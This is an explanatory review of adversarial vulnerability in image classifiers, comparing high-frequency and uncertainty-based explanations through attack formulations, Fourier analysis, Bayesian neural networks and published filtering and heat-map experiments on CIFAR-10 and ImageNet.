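# High-Frequency and Uncertainty-Based Explanations of Adversarial Vulnerability

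## Adversarial examples, image frequency and model uncertainty

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph. The altered copy looks the same as the original to a person, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly misclassifies the copy, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and researchers have argued about the cause since then.

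According to the high-frequency explanation, networks are vulnerable because their predictions depend on fine texture and pixel-level detail that people barely see. Uncertainty-based explanations attribute the vulnerability to what a model does not know, or to its failure to represent what it does not know. They suggest averaging over many plausible networks or taking the model's uncertainty into account. The idea that averaging matters is nearly as old as the discovery of adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) mention speculation that blamed extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with too little model averaging, and reject it as unnecessary.

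### Attacks as constrained maximisation

Szegedy and colleagues posed the attacker's problem as a minimisation: find the shortest perturbation that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong label, while every pixel stays in its legal range. Most later work fixes the size of the perturbation and asks how much damage it can do:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\delta$ the perturbation. The loss $L$ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With 256 brightness levels, a budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by at most eight levels. Some attacks use the Euclidean length of $\delta$ instead, which allows a large change in a few pixels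 if the rest stay the same. Both norms are crude measures of whether two images look the same to a person. The perturbation that maximises the loss within the budget may not produce an adversarial example, since the network may still classify the perturbed image correctly.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which solves a simplified version of the problem in one step. Close to $x$, the loss changes by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel $i$. Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full permitted size and the same sign as $g_i$, so the attack is

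$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Ordinary training uses gradients to adjust the weights for a fixed image. FGSM uses them to adjust the image for fixed weights.

The one-step answer is good only as far as the loss behaves like a straight line. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

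$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$ back to the edge of the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, run the attack repeatedly from random points inside the budget, in case one start leads to a poor local maximum. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. They also use the attack for adversarial training, a defence that generates adversarial examples during training and fits the weights to them.

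Robust accuracy is the matching measure of success. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the ideal version as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \min_{x':\,d(x',x)\le\epsilon} \alpha(f(x';\theta), y),$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $d$ measures distance, and $\alpha$ equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An input counts only if the network classifies everything within the budget correctly. Checking this exactly is impractical for most networks, so researchers usually report the share of test inputs that survive a named attack. That number is an upper bound. A weak attack makes a model look robust, and so does a network whose gradients are zero or uninformative, because FGSM and PGD then have nothing to follow.

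### Splitting an image into spatial frequencies

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness or colour varies across an image. A clear sky has low spatial frequencies, while grass and sensor noise have high ones. A Fourier or cosine transform measures these frequencies by writing the image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a coefficient for how much of that pattern the image contains.

A row of four pixels is small enough to do by hand. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, give the cosine transform of a row of $N$ pixels as

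$$g[k] = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N},$$

with $\lambda_0 = \sqrt{1/N}$ and $\lambda_k = \sqrt{2/N}$ otherwise. For $N=4$ there are four patterns. The pattern $k=0$ is constant, $k=1$ falls steadily from left to right (0.924, 0.383, −0.383, −0.924), $k=2$ dips and recovers, and $k=3$ changes sign at every pixel (0.383, −0.924, 0.924, −0.383).

Take a smooth row with brightness 2, 4, 6, 8. Its $k=1$ coefficient is 0.707 × (2×0.924 + 4×0.383 − 6×0.383 − 8×0.924), or about −4.46. Its $k=3$ coefficient is 0.707 × (2×0.383 − 4×0.924 + 6×0.924 − 8×0.383), or about −0.32. An alternating row with the same mean, 8, 2, 8, 2, gives a very different result:

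| Row | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 10 | −4.46 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 8, 2, 8, 2 | 10 | 2.30 | 0 | 5.54 |

The squared coefficients add up to the sum of the squared pixel values, so each one gives a share of the row's energy. Excluding the constant part, the highest frequency accounts for about 0.5 per cent of the energy in the smooth row and 85 per cent in the alternating one.

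Filtering means setting some coefficients to zero and transforming back. With the $k=3$ coefficient set to zero, the smooth row stays almost the same, at roughly 2.1, 3.8, 6.2, 7.9. The alternating row becomes 6.5, 5.6, 4.4, 3.5, a gradual decrease instead of an alternation.

Whole images work the same way in two dimensions. Wang and colleagues take the Fourier transform and treat the coefficients within a radius $r$ of the centre as the low-frequency part and the rest as the high-frequency part. Transforming the two sets back separately gives two images that add up to the original. The experimenter chooses where "high" begins. Wang and colleagues try radii from 4 to 16 on images 32 pixels wide, while Maiya and colleagues sort the 64 patterns of an 8 × 8 cosine block by frequency and split the list in the middle.

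Attacks that take the sign of the gradient complicate the measurement because, as Maiya and colleagues point out, the sign operation leaks low-frequency content into high frequencies. Suppose the loss gradient over four pixels is the smooth slope −3, −1, 1, 3, with 0.5 per cent of its energy at $k=3$. FGSM keeps only the signs, −1, −1, 1, 1, and this step edge has almost 15 per cent of its energy there. If an attack restricts a perturbation to a chosen range of frequencies and then takes signs, the result is therefore only approximately band-limited.

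### Two meanings of frequency

Research on neural networks uses "frequency" both for the spatial frequency of an image or perturbation and for a property of the classifier, and the two are easy to confuse. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, distinguish image frequency, the rate of change across neighbouring pixels, from response frequency, the rate at which a classifier's output changes as its input changes. Image frequency can be measured without a trained classifier. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, describe functions of low response frequency as ones that vary globally without local fluctuations.

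A perturbation's spatial frequency can be high when the classifier's output varies slowly with its input, and low when the output varies rapidly. For example, a classifier might depend only on an image's mean brightness $m$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and output "cat" when $\sin(100\pi m)$ is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 flips the label. This perturbation is uniform, so its spatial frequency is zero, even though the classifier's output oscillates rapidly with brightness. A linear classifier whose weights alternate in sign from pixel to pixel shows the opposite case. Its most damaging perturbation also alternates, at the highest spatial frequency the image can hold, but its score changes linearly with the input and never oscillates.

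Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation on the linear case. If a linear score has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, the FGSM perturbation shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, the shift is 3.07, enough to take a logistic classifier from 82 per cent confidence in the right class to 83 per cent in the wrong one. Random noise of $\pm 0.01$ per value would typically shift the score by only about 0.06 (if all the weights are of similar size), because most of the contributions cancel. So even a classifier that varies slowly can be vulnerable if it has many inputs and an attacker can make the changes to them all push the score in the same direction.

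*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) uses a probe to show that image frequency and the frequency of the target function are separate quantities. It perturbs training labels by an amount that depends on $\sin(2\pi f \langle X, F_k\rangle)$, where $F_k$ is a wave-patterned image of spatial frequency $k$ and $\langle X, F_k\rangle$ measures how much of that pattern the image $X$ contains. The value of $k$ determines which image pattern matters, and $f$ determines how quickly the target function responds to it.

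Xu and colleagues mention adversarial examples in connection with response frequency, because a small change to one pixel might change the output a lot if the function has strong high-frequency content. The high-frequency explanation is instead about image frequency. Evidence that networks tend to learn slowly varying functions, for instance, does not show which spatial frequencies an attacker will use.

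### A distribution over networks

Ordinary training returns one setting of the weights, but many other settings would fit the same data about as well and may give different predictions on inputs unlike the training images. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) represents this uncertainty with a probability distribution over weights. The prior $p(w)$ describes how plausible each setting is before training, and the likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$ measures how well that setting accounts for the data $\mathcal{D}$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, $p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)$.

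To classify an image, a BNN averages the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network, so one draws several weight settings from the posterior, or from an approximation of it, and averages their output probabilities. The methods differ mostly in how they draw the weights.

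Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape defined by the posterior. It simulates the motion with gradients computed on the full training set, and the end point of each run is a candidate for the next sample. Given enough time, the samples come from the true posterior, so researchers treat HMC as the reference method. However, it requires an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) spread the work over 512 specialised processors, and a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, put the practical limit at networks with a few hundred thousand weights.

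Variational inference approximates the true posterior instead of sampling from it. It searches a simpler family of distributions, often independent Gaussians, for the member closest to the posterior, which turns an integration problem into an optimisation problem. The choice of family limits how accurate the approximation can be. For example, a single Gaussian cannot represent several separate clusters of good weights.

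MC dropout takes even less computation. Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, and practitioners normally turn it off afterwards. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), by Gal and Ghahramani, interprets dropout as a form of variational inference. Under this interpretation, practitioners leave dropout on at test time, run the same image through the network several times and average the results.

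The maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution is the single most probable setting of the weights, with no averaging. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, point out that the usual penalty on large weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, so regularised training already finds a peak of the posterior. MAP is therefore the natural baseline for claims about the benefits of averaging.

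### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Sampled networks provide more than an average: one can also look at whether they agree. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. With base-2 logarithms, a 50/50 prediction between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain prediction has zero. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two terms:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y\mid x,w)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p(y\mid x,w))\big] + I(y;w).$$

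The expected entropy on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks. It is the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data themselves. The mutual information $I(y;w)$ measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which network is right. Smith and Gal interpret it as how much learning the label would tell us about the weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) instead describes it as how much learning the weights would reduce uncertainty about the label.

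Two equally weighted networks show what the split adds:

| Predictions of the two networks | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 99/1 and 1/99 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

Both pairs average to 50/50, so their total entropy is the same. If both networks predict 50/50, the image may be a badly written digit that really could be a 1 or a 7. If one predicts 99/1 and the other 1/99, both are confident and at least one is badly wrong. Each of these confident predictions has an entropy of $-0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.08$ bits, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks.

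The split cannot distinguish a confident error shared by both networks from a confident correct prediction, which matters under attack. If both networks give 99/1 in favour of the same wrong label, the total entropy is 0.08 bits and the mutual information is zero, just as they would be if the label were correct.

### What each explanation predicts

The high-frequency explanation predicts that attacks allowed to use any spatial frequency will concentrate in the high ones, and that a network that stops relying on high frequencies will become robust. The first prediction is the weaker test, because attacks could concentrate there for reasons, such as the sign operation, that have little to do with the cause of vulnerability. Testing the second means intervening to remove the reliance and then measuring robust accuracy, and a failure would be much stronger evidence against the explanation.

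Wang and colleagues explain adversarial vulnerability by assuming that people perceive only the low-frequency part of an image, while a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, processes both the low- and high-frequency parts. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, so the network may learn to use the high-frequency part, and an attacker can then alter that part without anyone noticing. They distinguish this from overfitting because high-frequency content can carry information that remains useful on new images.

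They also show that a network cannot be both accurate and robust on an image if it gives the image and its low-pass copy different labels and the copy lies within the budget. A person would give both the same label, so the network must be wrong about one of them. The argument is sound, but the condition on the budget is restrictive, so the result explains less about imperceptible attacks than it first seems to. Filtering the alternating row above changed two of its pixels by 3.6, more than half of the row's contrast. In a high-contrast image, a change that large relative to the contrast would far exceed a budget of 8/255.

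*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) predicts that attackers should need larger distortions if a model's decisions depend less on high-frequency features. It argues that low-frequency attacks tend to require larger distortions because the total absolute pixel change must be at least as large as the change in the lowest-frequency component. This argument gives the prediction little support, because with the standard Fourier transform the same inequality holds for every component. Under the largest-change norm, too, brightening every pixel by $\epsilon$ is the same size of distortion as alternating between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$. Whether networks are more sensitive to one than the other is an empirical question. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) still cites reliance on high-frequency features as a reason to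 target them when designing attacks.

Uncertainty-based explanations predict that averaging over a posterior should give higher robust accuracy than using a single network. If plausible networks make their mistakes in different directions, a perturbation that fools one of them will not fool the others, and the averaged prediction will stay correct. A fair test has to attack the averaged prediction itself. These explanations also predict that epistemic uncertainty should rise on attacked inputs, so that a system could reject them. Either prediction could hold without the other, since a BNN might mislabel attacked images but still flag them as uncertain.

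Smith and Gal give a geometric argument for treating high mutual information as a warning sign. Natural images fill only a thin region of the space of possible pixel values. If attacks push an image out of that region, the training data no longer constrain the model, the sampled networks extrapolate differently, and mutual information rises. The appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* states a similar expectation for corrupted images that lie far from the data. But Smith and Gal also point out that an attack that drives the averaged prediction towards a confident wrong answer lowers that prediction's total entropy, which is the upper limit on mutual information.

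The two explanations are compatible. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues note that the amplitudes of wave patterns in natural images tend to be inversely proportional to their spatial frequency. Training images therefore vary little in high-frequency directions, and may do little to determine how a network responds to changes in those directions. Networks that are plausible given the data would then respond differently to high-frequency perturbations, and averaging them would cancel much of their sensitivity. Both explanations would then describe the same weakness.

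That convergence depends on high-frequency sensitivity being arbitrary. If Wang and colleagues are right that high-frequency content helps to predict labels on new images, every plausible network may learn to use it in the same way. The networks would then fail together, and averaging them would not help even though the high-frequency explanation was correct. Conversely, networks might disagree mainly about coarse shape or colour, in which case averaging could help but the high-frequency explanation would be wrong.

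Both explanations could also be wrong. In the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, the damage comes from many small changes that line up with the weights, at whatever spatial frequencies those weights have. If all plausible networks trained on the data have nearly the same weights, filtering out fine detail leaves much of the attack in place, and the networks in the posterior don't disagree enough to reveal it.

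## The filtering and noise experiments behind the high-frequency explanation

The high-frequency explanation grew out of a few experiments published between 2018 and 2020. In some, researchers removed part of an image's frequency content and checked whether a network still recognised the image. In others, they added a single wave pattern and counted the new errors. Most of these experiments did not use worst-case attacks, which limits what they can show about adversarial examples.

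### Splitting images at a frequency radius

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They split each colour channel of an image into low- and high-frequency parts at a chosen frequency radius, then gave the network the low-frequency image and the high-frequency image separately. Their main examples are eight test images split at a radius of 12. The network labels the original and the high-frequency part of all eight correctly but mislabels the low-frequency part. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original, and the high-frequency part is barely visible.

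Eight out of eight is not a success rate, because Wang and colleagues selected these images to show that the pattern can occur. Their comments on other experiments suggest that it is not typical. They note that an ordinarily trained network ignores the high-frequency part at a radius of 4. That part contains everything in the radius-12 version plus a lot of coarser detail, so a network that could usually read the label from the finest content should probably do well on it. (The inference isn't airtight, since filtered images look unlike anything in the training set.)

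They also trained new networks on only one part of each image and tested them on unfiltered photographs. The second column below gives the approximate share of Fourier coefficients that count as "low" at each radius.

| Radius | Coefficients inside it | Test accuracy, trained on low part | Test accuracy, trained on high part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 19% | 71.5% | 9.2% |
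| 12 | 43% | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 78% | 77.1% | 12.8% |

All eight networks reached between 94 and 99 per cent accuracy on their own training images. But those trained on high frequencies at radii of 8 and above did little better on ordinary photographs than the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

Wang and colleagues conclude that low-frequency content generalises much better, and conjecture that this is why networks learn it first. In the first pass through correctly labelled data, their network classified about 40 per cent of the radius-4 low-frequency training images correctly. When they shuffled the labels, so that coarse appearance no longer predicted them, the network barely learned to classify those images. It also needed 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a comparable training accuracy.

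These numbers fit poorly with the idea that fine detail drives most predictions. But the test is biased against high frequencies, because the networks were trained on filtered images and tested on unfiltered ones. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used the same filter for training and testing on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their networks exceeded 50 per cent accuracy on high-frequency content that people can hardly see, and 30 per cent on images that low-pass filtering had reduced to globs of colour. Both ends of the spectrum evidently carry information about the label.

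Wang and colleagues also tested whether the high-frequency part is just noise that happens to correlate with the label. They used two simpler datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), and split the images with singular value decomposition, another common denoising method. They then looked for images that the network recognised from the discarded "noise" but not from the cleaned-up picture. They found none in MNIST, and far fewer in FashionMNIST than they had found with the frequency split. The frequency split therefore seems to isolate something more specific than noise.

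The paper also uses the eight CIFAR-10 images as evidence for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since the network labels each original correctly and its low-pass copy incorrectly. The paper doesn't show that the copies fall within an attacker's perturbation budget, and at a radius of 12 the filter discards more than half of the coefficients.

Yin and colleagues measured 96.3 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images for an ordinary network and 87.3 per cent for an adversarially trained one. This trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean images is compatible with the high-frequency explanation, but it would also follow from any other account in which robust training makes a network give up useful features.

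### Fourier heat maps

A Fourier heat map shows how sensitive a network is to each spatial frequency. The experimenter adds one wave pattern to the test images, records the error rate, and repeats this for every pattern. Each error rate becomes a coloured point on a grid of frequencies. Yin and colleagues define the perturbed image as

$$\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $U_{i,j}$ is a wave pattern of Euclidean length 1 at the frequency $(i,j)$, $v$ sets the size of the perturbation, and $r$ is +1 or −1 at random. They perturb each colour channel independently. On CIFAR-10 they use $v=4$, which changes the pixels of a 32 × 32 channel by 4/32 = 0.125 on average (as a root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1). That is about 32 of 256 brightness levels, or four times what a budget of 8/255 allows.

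Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, had already given a reason to test wave patterns. A convolutional layer computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of nearby input pixels, using the same weights everywhere. When the input is a wave, the output is a sum of shifted and rescaled copies of it, which is a wave of the same frequency. If we ignore the edges of the image, the layer therefore changes only the wave's strength and position.

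Suppose a layer subtracts the left-hand neighbour of each pixel from that pixel. It removes a uniform pattern and doubles an alternating one. Two such layers in a row quadruple the alternating pattern, because the strengths multiply. In a stack of convolutional layers without nonlinearities, the input direction that changes the output most is therefore a single wave pattern, possibly with different strengths in the three colour channels. This wave need not have a high frequency, since a layer that averages neighbouring pixels would preserve the uniform pattern and cancel the alternating one.

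Real networks have nonlinearities, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested whether the prediction still holds for them. Their attack adds the same wave to every image and needs only the predicted labels to find an effective frequency. They report the fool ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes. With a budget of 10/255 on CIFAR-10, the fool ratio across four architectures was 5 to 8 per cent for random noise and 51 to 82 per cent for the best single wave. On ImageNet, one wave chosen for all architectures together had a fool ratio of 35 to 50 per cent, compared with 8 to 12 per cent for random noise. Changing a single pixel by the full brightness range had almost no effect. Fully connected networks, which don't reuse the same weights across the image, mostly lacked these sensitive frequencies.

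Tsuzuku and Sato's results do not fit the high-frequency explanation well. On ImageNet, they found that networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones. On the smaller datasets, FGSM perturbations had most of their energy at the frequencies to which each network was sensitive, and these were not necessarily high. They call it a myth that adversarial perturbations tend to be high-frequency. Their maps put high frequencies at the centre, whereas later maps put low frequencies there.

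Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained adversarially and one trained on images with added Gaussian noise. The ordinary network made many errors when patterns at any but the lowest frequencies were added to the images. The other two were much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the very lowest. In a second test, the researchers filtered random noise to a chosen frequency band and scaled it to a fixed length. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two on the narrowest low-frequency band, but the other two did far better on high-frequency noise.

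The same division appears with more natural corruptions. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five severity levels for each corruption. Shot noise has relatively more high-frequency energy than natural images, while fog and reduced contrast act mainly on low frequencies.

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Fog | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
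| With Gaussian noise | 94% | 92% | 72% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 87% | 83% | 73% | 77% |

Yin and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards low-frequency information. That explains the noise column well, but it doesn't predict what happened when they trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns but much less robust to fog, with accuracy at the highest severity falling from 74 to 46 per cent. The average spectrum of a perturbation doesn't describe how its waves combine into a structure, and networks evidently respond to that structure.

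Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) produced another widely cited map while testing *AugMix*, a method that trains networks on mixtures of randomly altered images. They added each of the 32 × 32 patterns to the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Their ordinary network was robust at low frequencies, but its error rate exceeded 80 per cent at high ones. A network trained with Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, had a similar weakness. The AugMix network stayed robust at low frequencies and was far more robust at middle and high ones, even though the researchers had excluded noise and blur from its training alterations. A network can evidently lose much of its sensitivity to high-frequency patterns without training on anything similar.

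In the CIFAR-10 maps of Yin and colleagues and of Hendrycks and colleagues, ordinary networks tolerate noise best at the lowest frequencies. But Tsuzuku and Sato's ImageNet results show that the frequencies to which networks are most sensitive need not be the highest. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) that these frequencies depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

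### Removing one frequency at a time

*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, a work-in-progress paper, takes the opposite approach to a heat map and removes a frequency that the image already contains. Its measure, occluded frequency, is the resulting drop in the network's score for a class:

$$O_i = f^c(x) - f^c(x_{\text{without } i}).$$

Here $f^c$ is the score for class $c$ before the network converts its scores to probabilities. The method applies a cosine transform, sets all coefficients of one frequency to zero, transforms back and runs the network again. A large positive $O_i$ means the prediction depended on that frequency.

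The experiment compared an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with adversarially trained versions. In the ordinary network, middle and high frequencies contributed noticeably to the score. In the adversarially trained networks, their contributions were close to zero, and low frequencies accounted for most of the total. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* concludes that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they rely on high-frequency features. However, the lowest frequency contributed the most in every network, including the ordinary one.

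The paper's other main evidence comes from applying four attacks, including FGSM and PGD, to 200 CIFAR-10 images. The largest changes are at middle and high frequencies, but the paper measures each change relative to the coefficient in the clean image. Suppose an attack adds 1 to a low-frequency coefficient of 10 and 1 to a high-frequency coefficient of 0.1. The relative changes are 0.1 and 10. Natural images have much smaller coefficients at high frequencies, so even an attack with a flat spectrum would show much larger changes there on this measure.

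### A weak feature with a large weight

A toy linear classifier shows how the lowest frequency can contribute most to the score even though heat maps show that networks tolerate changes there best. It also gives the high-frequency explanation a concrete mechanism. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Let the classifier use two features, a low-frequency one $z_L$ and a high-frequency one $z_H$, with the score

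$$s = 0.1\,z_L + 2\,z_H.$$

A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". Across the images, $z_L$ has a spread of 10 and $z_H$ a spread of 0.5. Their typical contributions to the score are the same size, since 10 × 0.1 = 1 and 0.5 × 2 = 1. If occluding frequencies sets either feature to zero in a typical cat image, the score drops by 1, so the two features look equally important.

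Adding a fixed amount to a feature gives a very different result. Adding 1 to $z_L$ raises the score by 0.1, while adding 1 to $z_H$ raises it by 2. A cat image with $z_L=10$ and $z_H=0.5$ has a score of 2. An attacker who can change only $z_L$ has to lower it by more than 20 to flip the label, but lowering $z_H$ by just over 1 is enough. If the attacker can change both and uses the shortest Euclidean perturbation that flips the label, more than 99 per cent of its squared length is in $z_H$. A classifier that ignored $z_H$ would give this image a score of 1, and the attacker would have to lower $z_L$ by more than 10.

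Training can produce large weights on high-frequency coefficients without overfitting. These coefficients vary little in natural images, and a feature that varies little needs a large weight to contribute much to the score. An attacker can change the feature by more than it normally varies, and the large weight amplifies the change.

The mechanism depends on the network giving the weak feature a large weight. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 2, $z_H$ would typically contribute only 0.05 to the score and would be no easier to attack than $z_L$. The CIFAR-10 heat maps are consistent with large weights at high frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato's ImageNet map fits the toy model less well, because their networks were relatively robust at the highest frequencies, where natural images vary least.

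### From noise to worst-case attacks

A heat map shows the effect of one pattern at a time, but an attacker can combine many. Suppose a network makes an error once its score changes by 1, and there are 49 low-frequency patterns, each of which moves the score by 0.3 when added at length 1. None of them causes an error alone, so the centre of the heat map shows no sensitivity. But an attacker can add all 49 with the right signs at a length of 1/7 each. The combined perturbation still has length 1, but it moves the score by 49 × 0.3/7 = 2.1, more than twice the change needed. Testing with random noise also underestimates the danger, because the effects of the noise's components mostly cancel.

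Yin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own maps. The ordinary network was vulnerable even to average-case noise at every frequency except perhaps the very lowest, so they expected an attacker who searched only low frequencies to find errors easily. They used this to explain why JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, had failed as a defence. In the section heading, they deny that adversarial examples are strictly a high-frequency phenomenon.

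Direct measurements of PGD perturbations showed that their frequencies depend on the network under attack. For the ordinary network, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies, which is high-frequency only by comparison with natural images. An even spread also puts most of the energy outside a small radius because most Fourier coefficients are there. On a 32 × 32 image, about 95 per cent of them lie more than 4 units from zero frequency, and 57 per cent lie more than 12 units from it. For the adversarially trained network, the perturbations had a spectrum like that of natural images. A low-frequency perturbation can therefore still fool a network that has become less sensitive to high frequencies.

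The filtering experiments have a different gap. They measure how useful a feature is for predicting the label, but not how easy it is to attack. In the toy classifier, $z_L$ and $z_H$ are equally useful, but only one of them is easy to attack. A feature can also be easy to attack without being useful. For example, a third feature with a spread of 0.01 and a weight of 2 would typically contribute 0.02 to the score, so removing it would hardly affect accuracy, but changing it by 1 would still move the score by 2. The ImageNet networks that exceeded 50 per cent accuracy on nearly invisible detail show that high frequencies are informative, but not how large a perturbation of that detail an attacker would need.

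The comparison with adversarially trained networks comes closer to testing causation, since those networks are more robust and usually rely less on high frequencies. But adversarial training changes many things about a network at once, and the reduced reliance could be a side effect. The pattern also has exceptions. Wang and colleagues repeated their search for images that a network recognises only from the high-frequency part. They found none for an adversarially trained MNIST network, but for an adversarially trained FashionMNIST network they found more than before, and their gradient-free attack on high frequencies also worked better. A more direct test is to reduce a network's use of high frequencies by other means, such as smoothing its convolution kernels, as Wang and colleagues also tried, and then attack it at every frequency.

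## How the dataset and the architecture change the frequencies of an attack

By 2019, researchers had attacks that worked well at low frequencies. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, searched only for perturbations made of slowly varying waves. According to *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022), this restriction let an attacker succeed with fewer queries to the network and made the perturbations more likely to fool other networks. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, found that such attacks often succeeded against defended networks, and that restricting an attack to middle or high frequencies had no similar benefit. Having fewer coefficients to search could explain part of the advantage, but it wouldn't explain why low frequencies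 work better than a high-frequency band with the same number of coefficients.

These attacks are a problem for any claim that networks are vulnerable because of high frequencies in general. But much of the evidence for that claim came from CIFAR-10, and Maiya and colleagues tested whether the results depended on the dataset.

### Attacking one frequency at a time

Their attack, DCT-PGD, adds one operation to ordinary PGD. At each step it takes the cosine transform $D$ of the loss gradient, sets every coefficient outside the chosen band to zero with a mask $M$, transforms back, and only then takes the sign:

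$$\delta_f = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(D^{-1}(M \odot D(\nabla_x L))\big).$$

Maiya and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and on ImageNet and its smaller derivative TinyImageNet with a budget of 4/255. For each of the 64 cosine frequencies, they measured the networks' accuracy when the attack could use only that frequency.

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was most vulnerable at high frequencies and the adversarially trained one at low frequencies. On the other two datasets, the networks were vulnerable at the same frequencies before and after adversarial training, which improved robustness across the whole spectrum. The trends held when the researchers divided the spectrum into 16 bands and used a band-limited version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

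Maiya and colleagues found the same pattern in the networks' gradients. They took the gradient of the highest class score with respect to the perturbation and averaged its cosine transform over each validation set. The gradient was strongest towards the high frequencies for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but at low to middle frequencies for the ordinary ImageNet and TinyImageNet networks. They also repeated the occluded-frequency measurement from *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, and low frequencies dominated even without adversarial training. The shift from high to low frequencies that the earlier paper had attributed to adversarial training therefore seems to be largely specific to CIFAR-10.

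Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images with some of the coefficients in one frequency band randomly deleted, then tested them on unaltered images. They trained 36 networks per dataset, one for each combination of four bands and nine deletion rates. Deleting 90 per cent of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10, 10 per cent on TinyImageNet and 35 per cent on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest band had little or no effect on TinyImageNet or ImageNet. Here, the bands that mattered more for accuracy were also easier to attack, though this need not be true in general.

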